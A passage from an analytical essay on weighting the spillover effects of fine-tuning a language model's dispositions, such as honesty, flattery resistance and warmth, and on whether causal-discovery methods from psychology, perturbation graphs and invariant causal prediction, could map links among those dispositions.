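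A developer therefore needs to decide how much each outcome matters. If G<sub>ij</sub> is the change in disposition j after training on disposition i, and w<sub>j</sub> is the weight the developer gives to j, the benefit of training i is

$$B_i=\sum_j w_j\,G_{ij}$$

The weight is negative for dispositions the developer wants to reduce. Unlike out-influence, the sum includes the trained disposition itself, because improving it is usually part of the purpose of training.

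The weights can change which disposition is the better one to train. In the earlier invented matrix, training honesty changed honesty, resistance to flattery and warmth by 0.40, 0.20 and −0.10. Training resistance to flattery changed them by 0.30, 0.50 and −0.30. With equal weights, each has a benefit of 0.50. If the developer gives honesty a weight of 3, resistance to flattery 2 and warmth 1, training resistance to flattery has the larger benefit, 1.60 against 1.50.

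A good total can hide one serious harm, so the developer should also set limits, such as no detectable rise in compliance with dangerous requests, and register both the weights and the limits before training. If centrality predicts the size of the spillovers but not the benefit, the developer could still use it to decide which training runs need the broadest safety checks.

### What a causal graph would add

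Psychologists have tried two methods for learning causal structure from interventions. *Perturbation graphs, invariant prediction and causal relations in psychology* recommends one of them, the perturbation graph, which comes from biology. The graph has an arrow from A to B if changing A changes B by any route, so a spillover matrix already contains the same information.

A developer might also want to know how training one disposition changes another. Perhaps training honesty reduces sycophancy only because the model learns to keep its answer when a user objects, in which case it may be better to train that behavior directly. Biologists have tried to find direct links in networks by deleting the arrow between two nodes whenever an indirect path also connects them and every step of that path is stronger than the overall association between the two.

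This rule can delete real effects. Suppose A affects B through two separate routes, each with one intermediate variable, and every link is −0.2. Each route contributes (−0.2) × (−0.2) = 0.04, for a total of 0.08. If A also has a direct effect of −0.10 on B, the overall association is only −0.02, and the rule wrongly removes the direct arrow.

The other method, invariant causal prediction, avoids this mistake. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from the fact that a variable's relationship to its direct causes stays the same when someone intervenes on other variables. To find the causes of sycophancy, researchers would compare untrained copies of a model with copies trained on other dispositions. They would test every set of candidate causes and keep those whose relationship to sycophancy was the same in all groups. Only dispositions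 that appear in every remaining set count as causes. With tests at the 5% level, the chance of naming any false cause is at most 5%.

This guarantee depends mainly on the assumptions that no intervention acts directly on sycophancy and that no unmeasured variable affects both sycophancy and its causes. The standard version also assumes linear effects. Researchers don't have to know which of the other variables an intervention changed, which suits fine-tuning. But if training works by shifting a shared representation of character, it probably violates the first two assumptions.

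*The Search for Causality* (Kossakowski, Waldorp and van der Maas, 2021) compared five methods on simulated data. Two versions of invariant causal prediction did best in most conditions, and the two methods that delete arrows did badly. But with ten variables, the standard version did well only when the interventions were strong and precise. The other version allows for unmeasured causes, but it produced more false arrows as the samples grew.

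*The Search for Causality* and *Perturbation graphs*, both by the same three psychologists, apply invariant causal prediction to data from 30 people who rated 11 statements about eating meat. The participants then read scenarios that each challenged one statement, for example by asking them to imagine that animals are not inferior to humans, and rated all 11 statements again after each scenario. *Perturbation graphs* found links among seven of the statements, including a chain from thinking that eating meat is wrong, through support for a meat tax, to guilt.

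Kossakowski and colleagues think the method's assumptions are reasonable for these data. I am less sure, because each scenario also came with a question about how it influenced the person's attitude to eating meat, and that question may have changed several answers directly.

The computation required would be a further obstacle for language models. The method is practical for up to about 30 variables. With 49 dispositions, there are about 280 trillion possible sets of causes for each one, so researchers would have to narrow the list first. The method also requires training many copies of the model on each disposition. With 50 copies per disposition, the smallest sample size in Kossakowski and colleagues' simulations, 49 dispositions would take 2,450 training runs, about eight times as many as the test of centrality.
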